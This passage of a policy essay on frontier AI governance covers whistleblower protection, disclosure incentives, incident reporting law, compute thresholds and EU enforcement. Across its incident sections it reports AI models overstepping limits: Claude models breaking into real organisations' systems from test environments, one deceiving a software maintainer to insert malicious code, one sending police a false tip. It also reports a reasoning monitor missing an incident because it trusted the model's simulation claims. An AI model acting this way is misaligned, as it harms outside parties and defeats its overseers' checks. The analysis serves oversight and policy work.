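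Necessary redactions can still be informative. In its 2025 proposal for a transparency law, Anthropic suggested that companies briefly identify and justify each omission. SB 53 has a similar rule, but it covers only documents that companies publish to comply with the law, which would not normally include an outside evaluator's report. METR could disclose Anthropic's redactions because its contract allowed it to.

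### What employees can report

Employees may know about a problem that is never included in a report or seen by an evaluator. SB 53 protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate.

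Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must update the person who made a report every month and share reports with directors and senior officers at least quarterly, except any that accuse the recipient. In court, an employee must show that a protected report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard, that it would have taken the same action without the report.

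These protections are strong but cover few people. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies, and according to the Assembly analysis, contractors lost their protection. An engineer who trains models but has no responsibility for risk may also fall outside the definition, although that engineer might be the first to notice that a model can do a researcher's job. Other employees can still report violations under California's general whistleblower law, but it helps them less when a danger breaks no law, which is likely in a field with so few binding rules.

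SB 53 does not include speaking to an outside evaluator in its list of protected reports. That gap became important on 9 October 2026, when OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, the Associated Press reported. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

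The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what the policies allowed. Both accounts could be partly true, because someone can break a confidentiality rule while raising a real safety concern. If the dispute is only about what the researchers told METR, SB 53's special protections may not help them even if their account is correct. They would have a stronger claim if they had also reported the danger to a manager or the attorney general and could link that report to their dismissal.

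Fear of dismissal can suppress information even when a company has acted fairly. Suppose ten employees know about a flaw in a safety test, and each independently has a 20% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.8^10 = 89%

If the dismissals made staff more cautious and cut each person's chance to 5%, the result would be

1 − 0.95^10 = 40%

A company that wants evaluators to work inside it could reduce this risk by telling staff in writing what they may share with the evaluators. Legislators could go further by adding approved evaluators to the list of people employees can safely report to.

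### Whether disclosure rewards vagueness

It is much easier to show that a company broke a promise to test every model before staff use it widely than a promise to do "appropriate" testing. SB 53 strengthens the incentive to make vague promises by penalising companies that fail to follow their own frameworks. It exempts false statements made reasonably and in good faith, so an honest estimate that proves wrong should not lead to a fine. But it has no such exemption for a company that tries in good faith to keep an ambitious commitment and fails.

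Companies that disclose more can also draw more criticism. METR and Zvi Mowshowitz could criticise Anthropic's staff surveys in detail because Anthropic had published so much about them. They would have had less to criticise if a company had written only "our experts judge the risk to be low".

Economists have a standard argument that staying silent about risk should not benefit a company. Suppose five companies pose yearly risks of 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%, and each can prove its figure to readers. If all stay silent, readers assume the average of 3% for each, so the companies at 1% and 2% gain by publishing. Readers then assume 4% for the remaining three, so the company at 3% gains by publishing. That raises the average for the last two to 4.5%, so the company at 4% publishes too. Only the company at 5% stays silent, and readers can infer that it is the riskiest.

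The argument breaks down when some companies have a good reason for silence. Suppose there are two companies at each level, and one of each pair can't publish without exposing a real trade secret. Of the other five, those at 1%, 2% and 3% publish. The average risk of the companies that stay silent is then

(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 4 + 5) / 7 = 3.4%

The two companies that could have published risk figures of 4% and 5% benefit from withholding them, because readers can't tell them apart from the five with real secrets. Requiring companies to justify their redactions makes this harder, but only if someone checks the justifications. Weak measurement also means that a company can't easily prove its risk is 1%, even if it wants to.

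Most proposed remedies would limit a company's freedom to decide what to disclose. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urges Google DeepMind to make its thresholds measurable. A New York bill, summarised in Legilist's *S 10456* (2026), would have the state office set minimum standards for frameworks, but it has been in committee since May. The office will already have a simpler tool, because under *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026), companies must file a statement every two years containing whatever information the office requires. The office could ask every company the same questions about its surveys, dissenting staff and uncertain estimates, which would make missing answers easy to spot.

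Standard questions would not show whether the answers were true. *The Frontier Act* (2026), a July bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would use licensed outside bodies to assess whether the largest developers' frameworks and practices are adequate. The need for verification extends well beyond the United States. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) examined 24 countries and found that most had relatively well-prepared institutions but weaker verification and accountability. They call for safety commitments that others can check, compare and track over time.

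Minimum standards can require a company to state what evidence would change its assessment of a risk, even when nobody knows how to measure that risk precisely. Requiring a precise figure in such cases would encourage companies to make up numbers. The standards would also put candid companies at less of a disadvantage, because their vaguer competitors would have to answer the same questions.

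## How incident reports reveal what tests missed

Disclosure rules can only reveal what a company already knows about its models, but the company can learn something new from an incident even when its benchmarks are saturated. In September 2026, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment as severe as the conduct it later found in its own records.

An event leads to better safeguards only if people notice it, classify it, report it, investigate its cause, share the findings and act on them. In most of the best-known cases of 2026, it took months for anyone to notice the event.

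| Event | When it happened | Who found it | Delay before discovery | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models break into three organisations' systems | From April 2026 | Anthropic, searching old transcripts on 24 July | About three months for the earliest | 30 July |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | January 2026 | Anthropic, gathering transcripts for METR in August | About seven months | 9 September |
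| Models take unsanctioned actions in UK government tests | 25–28 July 2026 | The testers' own security team, on 28 July | Up to three days | 4 August |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends Philadelphia police a false tip | 18 July 2026 | Anthropic | More than two months | 9 October |
| Biological-weapon filters are off for contractors | May 2025 to April 2026 | Not named in press accounts | Up to eleven months | 14 August |

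### Events that nobody noticed

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar cases, as it describes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and had found three incidents by the next day. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that provided the test environment, had left a connection open.

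The evidence had been in the files since April, and the search that found it took a day. The two victims Anthropic could reach at first had not noticed anything either.

The July search missed the January case because the AI agent Anthropic used to find relevant transcripts overlooked a set that also involved internet access. After staff came across that set in August, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic reported that this search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

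That result did not rule out milder cases, and Anthropic disclosed several a month later. In one, it had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, and the model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site for unsolved murders. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic took more than two months to find out. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the event (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026). The police then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). The spam filter prevented any harm, but it also meant that no detective saw the tip and asked where it came from.

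AISI, which ran the UK government tests, was much quicker. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system and stopped every run within about an hour. But the alert came from general network monitoring three days after the activity began, and nobody was watching the tests themselves. In the most serious case, a model tried to get malicious code into a public software project and deceived its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI acknowledged that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

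The gap in Anthropic's biological-weapon filters lasted longest because the fault that turned off the filters also turned off the logs. The Next Web reports that the filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later had a model read everything they had sent, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety testing. Staff read those 62 and found no clear misuse. Anthropic still retroactively raised its February risk rating from "very low" to "low" and concluded that it probably had more such gaps than it had thought.

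In April, an outside tip revealed a separate problem on the same platforms. A few contractors had gained unauthorised access to several models, including Claude Mythos Preview, through a route that had been open for weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it.

### Getting the explanation wrong

In July, Anthropic described the break-ins as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It said the models had believed that everything they could reach was part of the exercise. It was also somewhat encouraged that its newest model, an internal research model, stopped on its own after realising that its target was real.

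By September, Anthropic had withdrawn its earlier explanation of the incidents. Researchers had rerun the models from chosen points in the transcripts, sometimes after editing the evidence the models saw. The research model kept attacking in most of the reruns, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking when the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. It said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what the models said they believed.

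How an incident is classified determines the remedy. If an open connection was the only problem, closing it is enough, but if the model was reckless, it may do similar damage the next time someone makes a mistake with its environment.

AISI's researchers reached a similar view of their own incident in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). They recreated the test and found that the model often attacked people even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Otherwise, evaluators could excuse almost anything a model did in a test if it suspected it was being tested.

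### What the law makes companies report

SB 53 and the RAISE Act define a "critical safety incident" in nearly the same way. An event counts if someone dies or is injured because of unauthorised access to a model's weights or loss of control of a model, or if a catastrophic risk causes harm. The California State Assembly analysis describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An event that causes no harm counts only if a model deceived its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows increased catastrophic risk. SB 53 excludes deception in tests designed to bring it out. The encyclopedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* gives New York's version as deception "outside of an evaluation context".

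The EU's AI Act also defines a serious incident by its results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The code of practice sets reporting deadlines according to the harm: two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

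| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" in the Act, 2 to 15 days in the code |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Near misses | Only if a model deceived its developer | Only if a model deceived its developer | Only as background to a serious incident |
| Use inside the company | Covered, and the report must mention it | Covered, and the report must mention it | The code covers a model's whole life cycle |
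| Internal tests | Covered if they cause the listed harm, with deception in tests designed for it excluded | Covered if they cause the listed harm, with deception in evaluations excluded | Disputed for models not yet on the market |

The European Commission's planned investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI may settle the dispute over internal tests.

Anthropic probably had no duty under SB 53 to report any of the five events in the first table. None caused known deaths or injuries, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The law also covers models that deceive their developer, but Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four break-ins, and the models in the British tests deceived outsiders. The RAISE Act would probably have made no difference had it been in force. The break-ins come closest to the EU code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches.

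New York's legislature had passed a broader version of the RAISE Act in June 2025. It covered events such as a model acting autonomously without a user's request, or a critical failure of technical controls, if they gave demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. Both the break-ins and the missing filters might have qualified. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the final version, signed in March 2026, aligned key definitions with California's but kept the shorter deadline.

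The shorter deadline would bring a report forward by at most 12 days. That could matter a lot during an attack, but it would have made little difference to the January break-in, which went unnoticed for about seven months. Under the Californian text, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, the 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that never searches its records can leave an incident unreported without missing the deadline. Requiring developers to monitor tests as they run, or to search old transcripts at fixed intervals, would speed up reporting more than a shorter deadline would.

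SB 53 applies to frontier developers, so an outside tester such as AISI has no duty to report under it. Anyone may send a report to California's Office of Emergency Services, but the office is only required to review those from developers. A developer's report must include only the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description and whether the event involved internal use. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists the same four items for New York. Neither state requires the report to include when the event began or how long the company took to find it, which would have been the most revealing facts about the 2026 cases. In California, a developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to, even if its first explanation was as mistaken as Anthropic's was in July.

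Anthropic's October disclosures, which included cases on government websites, led the White House to require reporting from AI companies, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026).

### Sharing the findings and changing safeguards

California keeps incident reports out of its public records. The Office of Emergency Services must instead publish anonymised, aggregated information about them each year, with the first report due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Because there are so few frontier developers, the office will have to leave out many details to keep them anonymous. The first report may also contain none of the year's best-known cases, since the law probably didn't require companies to report them.

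Voluntary publication did more in 2026. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's search, and Anthropic urged other companies to do the same. AISI reviewed about 40,000 old transcripts after its own incident, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. But companies can still withhold the most useful cases. The Next Web reports that when one of Anthropic's models reviewed the draft August risk report, it objected that the company had fully redacted one of the incidents most informative about alignment. The model suggested publishing a version without the identifying details.

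The incidents also led to new tests, including an Anthropic hacking exercise that could not be solved within its stated limits. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the improvement means for real systems. Its earlier test suite had never combined mixed signs of whether the environment was real with a task that had no legitimate solution.

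Testers have also tightened their controls. AISI now requires a justification for giving a model internet access and is building monitors that can block actions during a test. It had accepted the risk of open access with earlier models and admits it did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. Anthropic restricted some types of internet access during testing after the October cases, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

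Anthropic also checked whether its newer monitors would have caught the three incidents it had reported in July. The monitors that block actions as they happen caught them reliably. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because it classified the actions as harmless based on the model's claims about a simulation. A company that depended on this monitor would have no record of that incident.

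### What an absence of reports proves

Suppose an event has probability p each time someone uses a model. The chance of seeing no events in n independent uses is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that would still give a clean record 5% of the time is the 95% upper bound:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

If people detect only a share d of the events, each use produces a detected event with probability p × d, and the bound becomes

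p ≈ 3 / (n × d)

After 100,000 uses without a known event, the upper bound on the event rate is 0.003% if people would have noticed every event, and 0.03% if they would have noticed one in ten. At a million uses a day, there could still be up to 30 events daily in the first case and 300 in the second.

The share of incidents detected is usually a guess, but the 2026 searches give some idea of it. Anthropic had noticed none of the four break-ins before OpenAI's disclosure, so its clean record was almost no evidence that such events hadn't happened. The July search found three of the four incidents now known, so it caught at most 75% of all such incidents. A company could estimate the share more directly by planting fake incidents in its logs and counting how many its reviewers find.

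The formula also requires uses to be independent. The contractors generated 133 million exchanges, but one person with bad intentions could have been behind thousands of them, so counting people is safer. If the review found no misuse among 50,000 people and would have caught every misuser, the bound is 0.006%, or about three people. If it would have caught only a tenth of the misusers, the bound is about 30 people, and a handful could be enough to cause a biological catastrophe.

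Nobody can collect enough uses of a model to establish the rate of a very rare event, even a catastrophe that people would certainly notice. Showing that a catastrophe happens in fewer than one in a billion uses would take three billion uses without one, which is more than eight years at a million uses a day. Developers replace their leading models every few months, and the count starts again with each new model unless the company can argue that it behaves like the old one in the ways that matter. That argument is doubtful when the new model is more capable.

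A clean record also applies only to the conditions that produced it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs of AISI's tests. The testers had disabled its cyber safeguards, given it open internet access and set it a hard task that in some runs wrongly appeared to have no legitimate solution. Millions of ordinary conversations would have been little help in predicting that rate, which also doesn't measure how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use.

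### Why pilots report their own mistakes

A 1974 crash showed the aviation industry the value of reporting near misses. In December of that year, a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Its crew had taken an ambiguous clearance as permission to descend. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no national system for warning pilots at other airlines.

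The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over the reports in 1976. Its analysts can phone a reporter with questions. They then remove identifying details, warn the people who can fix an urgent hazard and add the report to a public database. The FAA generally can't use a report to punish the person who sent it. Someone who reports an accidental violation within ten days will normally escape a fine or suspension even if the FAA learns about it another way. These protections don't cover accidents or crimes. The system now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

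AI incident reporting has no equivalent of NASA, a trusted recipient with technical expertise and no power to punish. California's emergency office is not separate from enforcement in the same way, because it may pass reports to other agencies and the state attorney general enforces the same law. Neither state law promises leniency to a company or engineer who promptly reports their own mistake.

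Anonymity would also be harder to protect. Pilots, controllers and mechanics work for many employers and often make similar mistakes, so a report without names could have come from any of thousands of people. Only a few teams run frontier models, so a description of an unusual test might identify the team.

Legislators could set up a neutral body to receive incident reports and could protect the people who file them, but people can't report incidents they haven't noticed. Pilots usually find out quickly when they have nearly hit a mountain, whereas nobody at Anthropic knew about the January break-in until August, so nobody could have reported it before then. For AI, confidential reports can only supplement automatic monitoring and searches of old records.

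Developers have an advantage over airlines in investigating incidents. They can keep a nearly complete record of what a model did and rerun the model from any point with one fact changed, which is how Anthropic discovered that its first explanation was wrong.

### Whether incidents come too late

One objection is that a system that learns from events cannot prevent the first catastrophe. This is certainly true of a catastrophe with no forerunners. Where there are near misses, the outcome depends on how many of them people notice. Suppose that ten near misses typically come before a certain kind of disaster, and that companies independently notice each with a probability of 10%. The chance of at least one warning is

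1 − 0.9^10 = 65%

If they noticed half of the near misses, it would be 99.9%. Better monitoring can therefore help a great deal before a disaster happens, but only if investigators finish in time. The TWA crash came about six weeks after United's near miss. Anthropic took 47 days, from 24 July to 9 September, to replace a mistaken explanation with a better one.

Incident reports are most likely to give early warning of careless agents, because a reckless model tends to cause small problems in many places before it causes a large one. They help much less against someone secretly building a weapon, who would hide failed attempts and might need to succeed only once. For that threat, the most visible warning sign may be a failed safeguard, such as the eleven months without filters. California and New York don't require companies to report such a failure unless it leads to one of the listed harms.

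## How regulators act without a reliable measure of capability

AI developers need to know in advance whether a law's duties, such as reporting incidents, apply to them. A model's danger depends largely on what it can do, but benchmarks are too weak to provide a test of capability that a court could enforce. Legislators have mostly used computing power and revenue instead, because these are easier to measure, and the EU also lets officials designate particular models.

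### Computing power, revenue and designation

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" (roughly, a risk of large-scale harm across the EU) if training it took more than 10^25 operations. An operation is a single addition or multiplication. California and New York set the line ten times higher, at 10^26. A common estimate of the total is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

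where the parameters are the model's weights. A model with 300 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens takes about 2.7 × 10^25 operations, which is over the European line but well under the American one.

Officials can use a company's records to check how much computation went into training a model, without running the model. If 10,000 chips each did 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second for 90 days, the total was about 3.1 × 10^25 operations. The company can also work out the total before training begins, so it knows which rules will apply.

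Computing power measures the resources used to train a model, which can be a poor guide to its abilities. Suppose a company collects a frontier model's answers and uses them to train a smaller one, with 30 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens. The training takes 1.8 × 10^24 operations, less than a fifth of the European threshold, but the small model may have picked up much of the large one's skill at, say, breaking into networks. Another company might use 2.7 × 10^25 operations to train a model on poor data with outdated methods, and end up with one weaker than free models. European law would presume that only the second company's model was risky.

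A fixed threshold also becomes less strict as methods improve. If better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take 1.1 × 10^25 in two years and 3.7 × 10^24 in three. By then, a developer could match today's frontier without crossing either threshold. The European Commission can adjust its threshold, and California's Department of Technology must recommend each year from 2027 whether to update the state's definitions.

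California uses a revenue threshold to spare small companies paperwork. Its heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to frontier developers that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A start-up with $2 billion from investors and no sales could therefore train a model as powerful as any and face only the lighter duties. If it launched the model in February 2027 and earned $3 billion that year, the full duties would begin in January 2028, when it might already have replaced the model several times.

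The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent. Officials could use this power to cover a small model trained on a large one's answers, provided that they know about the model and can tell what it can do. But the criteria include benchmark results, which are unreliable, and the number of users, which could lead officials to designate a popular but harmless customer-service model.

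| Trigger | Dangerous model it can miss | Harmless model it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | A small model trained on a stronger model's answers | A large model trained inefficiently |
| Revenue | A well-funded start-up's first model | A rich company's weak model, if it also passes the compute line |
| Designation | A model that officials do not know about or have misjudged | A weak model with many users |

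### What experts think of thresholds

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked experts in autumn 2024 how much they agreed with 98 statements about thresholds. It scored their answers from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Researchers from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the OECD and Oxford invited 379 people, and 166 took part.

| Statement | Average score |
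|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how people set thresholds | 1.54 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| There should be a single compute threshold | −0.53 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts disagreed most about the proposal to define some thresholds by training compute, but they widely agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a model's risk is unacceptable. In a public consultation that ran alongside the survey, 26 of the 45 participants wanted compute thresholds to complement other kinds, and three thought compute thresholds were enough on their own. One participant warned that a threshold set too high would become "a decorative measure rather than a meaningful indicator of risk".

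Private-sector respondents were less supportive of outside scrutiny. On average, they slightly opposed using compute to pick out models for closer examination (−0.17), while other respondents favoured it (0.79). They were also less supportive of telling an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold. I'd treat these gaps with caution, since the private-sector averages are all multiples of one twelfth and may come from as few as 12 people. Schuett and colleagues also didn't ask whether thresholds were a good idea, and they acknowledge that this may have nudged respondents towards them.

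Compute is therefore most defensible as a filter. Regulators can examine any developer whose compute total exceeds a threshold, then use other evidence to decide what that developer must do. The AI Act partly works this way, because a developer over the threshold may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie review that Ziosi co-wrote, treats the choice of which companies to cover as one of California's important early decisions. It also describes a dilemma in which acting too soon may entrench bad policy and waiting may leave people exposed. A wide filter with light initial duties eases that dilemma, since the developer of a harmless model that is wrongly included mostly faces some extra paperwork.

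### What the European Commission can do

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office. Its powers require different amounts of knowledge about what a model can do.

The Commission can demand documents and information with almost no evidence about a model's capability, and it can fine a company that refuses or sends misleading answers. If the documents are not enough, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require access to the model, including its source code. Its testers would face the same difficulties as the developer's, such as saturated tests and models that detect signs of an evaluation, and they would probably know the model less well.

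It can also require a developer to add safeguards if its evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, and can restrict a model's sale or have the model withdrawn. A developer would be most likely to challenge such an order in court, and the outcome could well depend on the weakest measurements.

The European Commission can fine a company for failing to assess a risk or keep a record, without proving that its model is dangerous. Officials can establish these failures from the company's files. Fines go up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

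### Whether European law reaches a test

The first real test of these powers concerns the models that broke out of test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was looking into both companies. The Commission asked them for details, including whether the models had affected any organisation based in the EU. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the replies.

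The companies have a serious legal argument that the AI Act does not cover these break-ins, because they happened during tests and the Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Lawyers were already contesting the Act's reach in October, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Bloomberg's sources took the opposing view that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

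Two passages in the Act help the Commission. Developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce risks that may come from developing a model, as well as from selling and using it. The research exemption also does not cover "testing in real world conditions". A model that attacks a real company over the open internet seems to be in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as something a developer does on purpose to gather data outside a laboratory, and an accidental escape from a simulation does not fit that definition well. The exemption is also weaker for a model that was already on sale when the company tested it. The companies can also point out that the break-ins all took place before 2 August, although duties for newly released models had applied for a year by then.

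If the exemption covers the break-ins, the Commission will have little authority over the period when a developer knows least about its model. If it doesn't, companies may run fewer risky tests or be less willing to search their old records, which is how Anthropic found its own cases. The Commission could reduce that reluctance to search by treating prompt disclosure as a reason for a lower fine.

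### Testers with few powers to compel

The UK's AISI has more experience testing frontier models than most regulators, but no law requires companies to give it access. The US Commerce Department turned its own institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 and has also relied on voluntary agreements.

| Body | How it gets access to a model | What it can do about a bad result |
|---|---|---|
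| EU AI Office | Can require it | Demand safeguards, restrict the model, seek a fine |
| UK AISI | The developer agrees | Advise the developer and ministers, publish findings |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | The developer agrees | Advise the developer and other agencies |

Voluntary access can work well because a company that expects advice rather than a penalty has less reason to hide a model's worst behaviour. AISI has been able to examine models such as Claude Mythos 5.2 before release. But the company can end the arrangement or allow too little time for testers to learn much. An institute that relies on voluntary access therefore has some reason to avoid offending the company, as does METR.

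Putting the testers inside a regulator would give them legal powers but make companies somewhat less candid with them. Keeping the testers separate, with a rule that the regulator can call on them when a company refuses access, might preserve more of both the legal power and the candour. The US government can already act without its testers, as the Commerce Department did with its order against Claude Fable 5.

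Congress has not yet decided what the federal role should be. Senator Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released principles in October that look to the federal government for testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). In the House, Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with Democratic support. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the broader Great American AI Act.

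The bipartisan Obernolte-Franklin bill would set duties according to the developer's size, with uniform national standards for audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk. Its sponsors want to avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Any bill that Congress has not passed when its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. For now, the binding American rules written for frontier developers come from the states.

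### The cryptography warning of December 2026

Governments can act quickly without a statute or a benchmark if a company brings them evidence in private. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the country's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography (encryption designed to withstand quantum computers). The NSA explained that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the NSA added in a joint statement with two other agencies that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

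Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI identified themselves as the source. In a joint statement, they disclosed that each had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). They said the weaknesses did not affect the new US post-quantum standards, and that they had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also promised to move their systems to the new standards by mid-2027, years earlier than planned.

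Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and relevant to algorithms in use. Its technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, would not name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The centre had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, so its confirmation was not wholly independent. It kept its existing timetable for organisations to move their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030, though Whitehouse stressed that the deadlines were not optional. NSA was addressing more sensitive networks, which explains some of the difference in urgency, but an outsider still could not tell from the discovery whether to hurry.

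| Claim | What an outsider could check in early December |
|---|---|
| The weaknesses are real | Nothing directly, without the methods or the names of the algorithms |
| The post-quantum standards are unaffected | The standards are public, but not the attack to try against them |
| There is no immediate threat | Only whether anyone has noticed an attack |
| The companies will switch by mid-2027 | Whether their public services accept the new encryption, once they have switched |

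The withheld details left room for guesswork. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026), experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematician who has worked on cryptography, told Paoletto in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare." These reactions are compatible, because a weakness can be real and still fall far short of letting anyone read encrypted messages.

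This was an unusually easy case for acting on private evidence. The companies were reporting that something was possible, and a government mathematician can confirm a weakness by reading a sound argument for it. The reassurance that there was no immediate threat is harder to confirm, because it depends on what rivals know and how fast they could turn the mathematics into an attack. The recommended response was also sensible whether or not the finding was serious, since organisations needed to adopt the new standards anyway. Ordering a company to withdraw a model on secret evidence would do much more damage if the evidence were wrong.

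There was good reason to keep the method secret, because publishing it could have helped attackers. But there were options between publishing everything and naming nothing. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the privacy and security researcher Christopher Soghoian (2026) argues that the government should brief independent cryptographers and let them talk. He also wants NIST, which sets civilian cryptography standards, to make the public statements, rather than NSA, which also gathers foreign intelligence and can benefit from weak encryption. NIST (2026) published its own statement on 3 December, a day after the warning. If a weakness is severe enough to break messages in practice, the companies could also demonstrate it by decrypting messages that outsiders had chosen, without revealing how.

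Soghoian, citing a Reuters report of 6 December, writes that NSA had already shut down AI cryptography research at the companies and proposed rules for future work. The companies' statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The disagreement concerns who may study the security of everyone's encryption, but outsiders can't weigh it properly while the evidence remains secret.

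### Who has to prove what

The outcome of most disputes over a model depends on who has the burden of proof when the evidence is inconclusive. Some laws forbid release until the developer shows that the model is safe. Drug regulation works this way, and manufacturers can meet the burden by running trials. Other laws permit release until the regulator shows that the model is dangerous.

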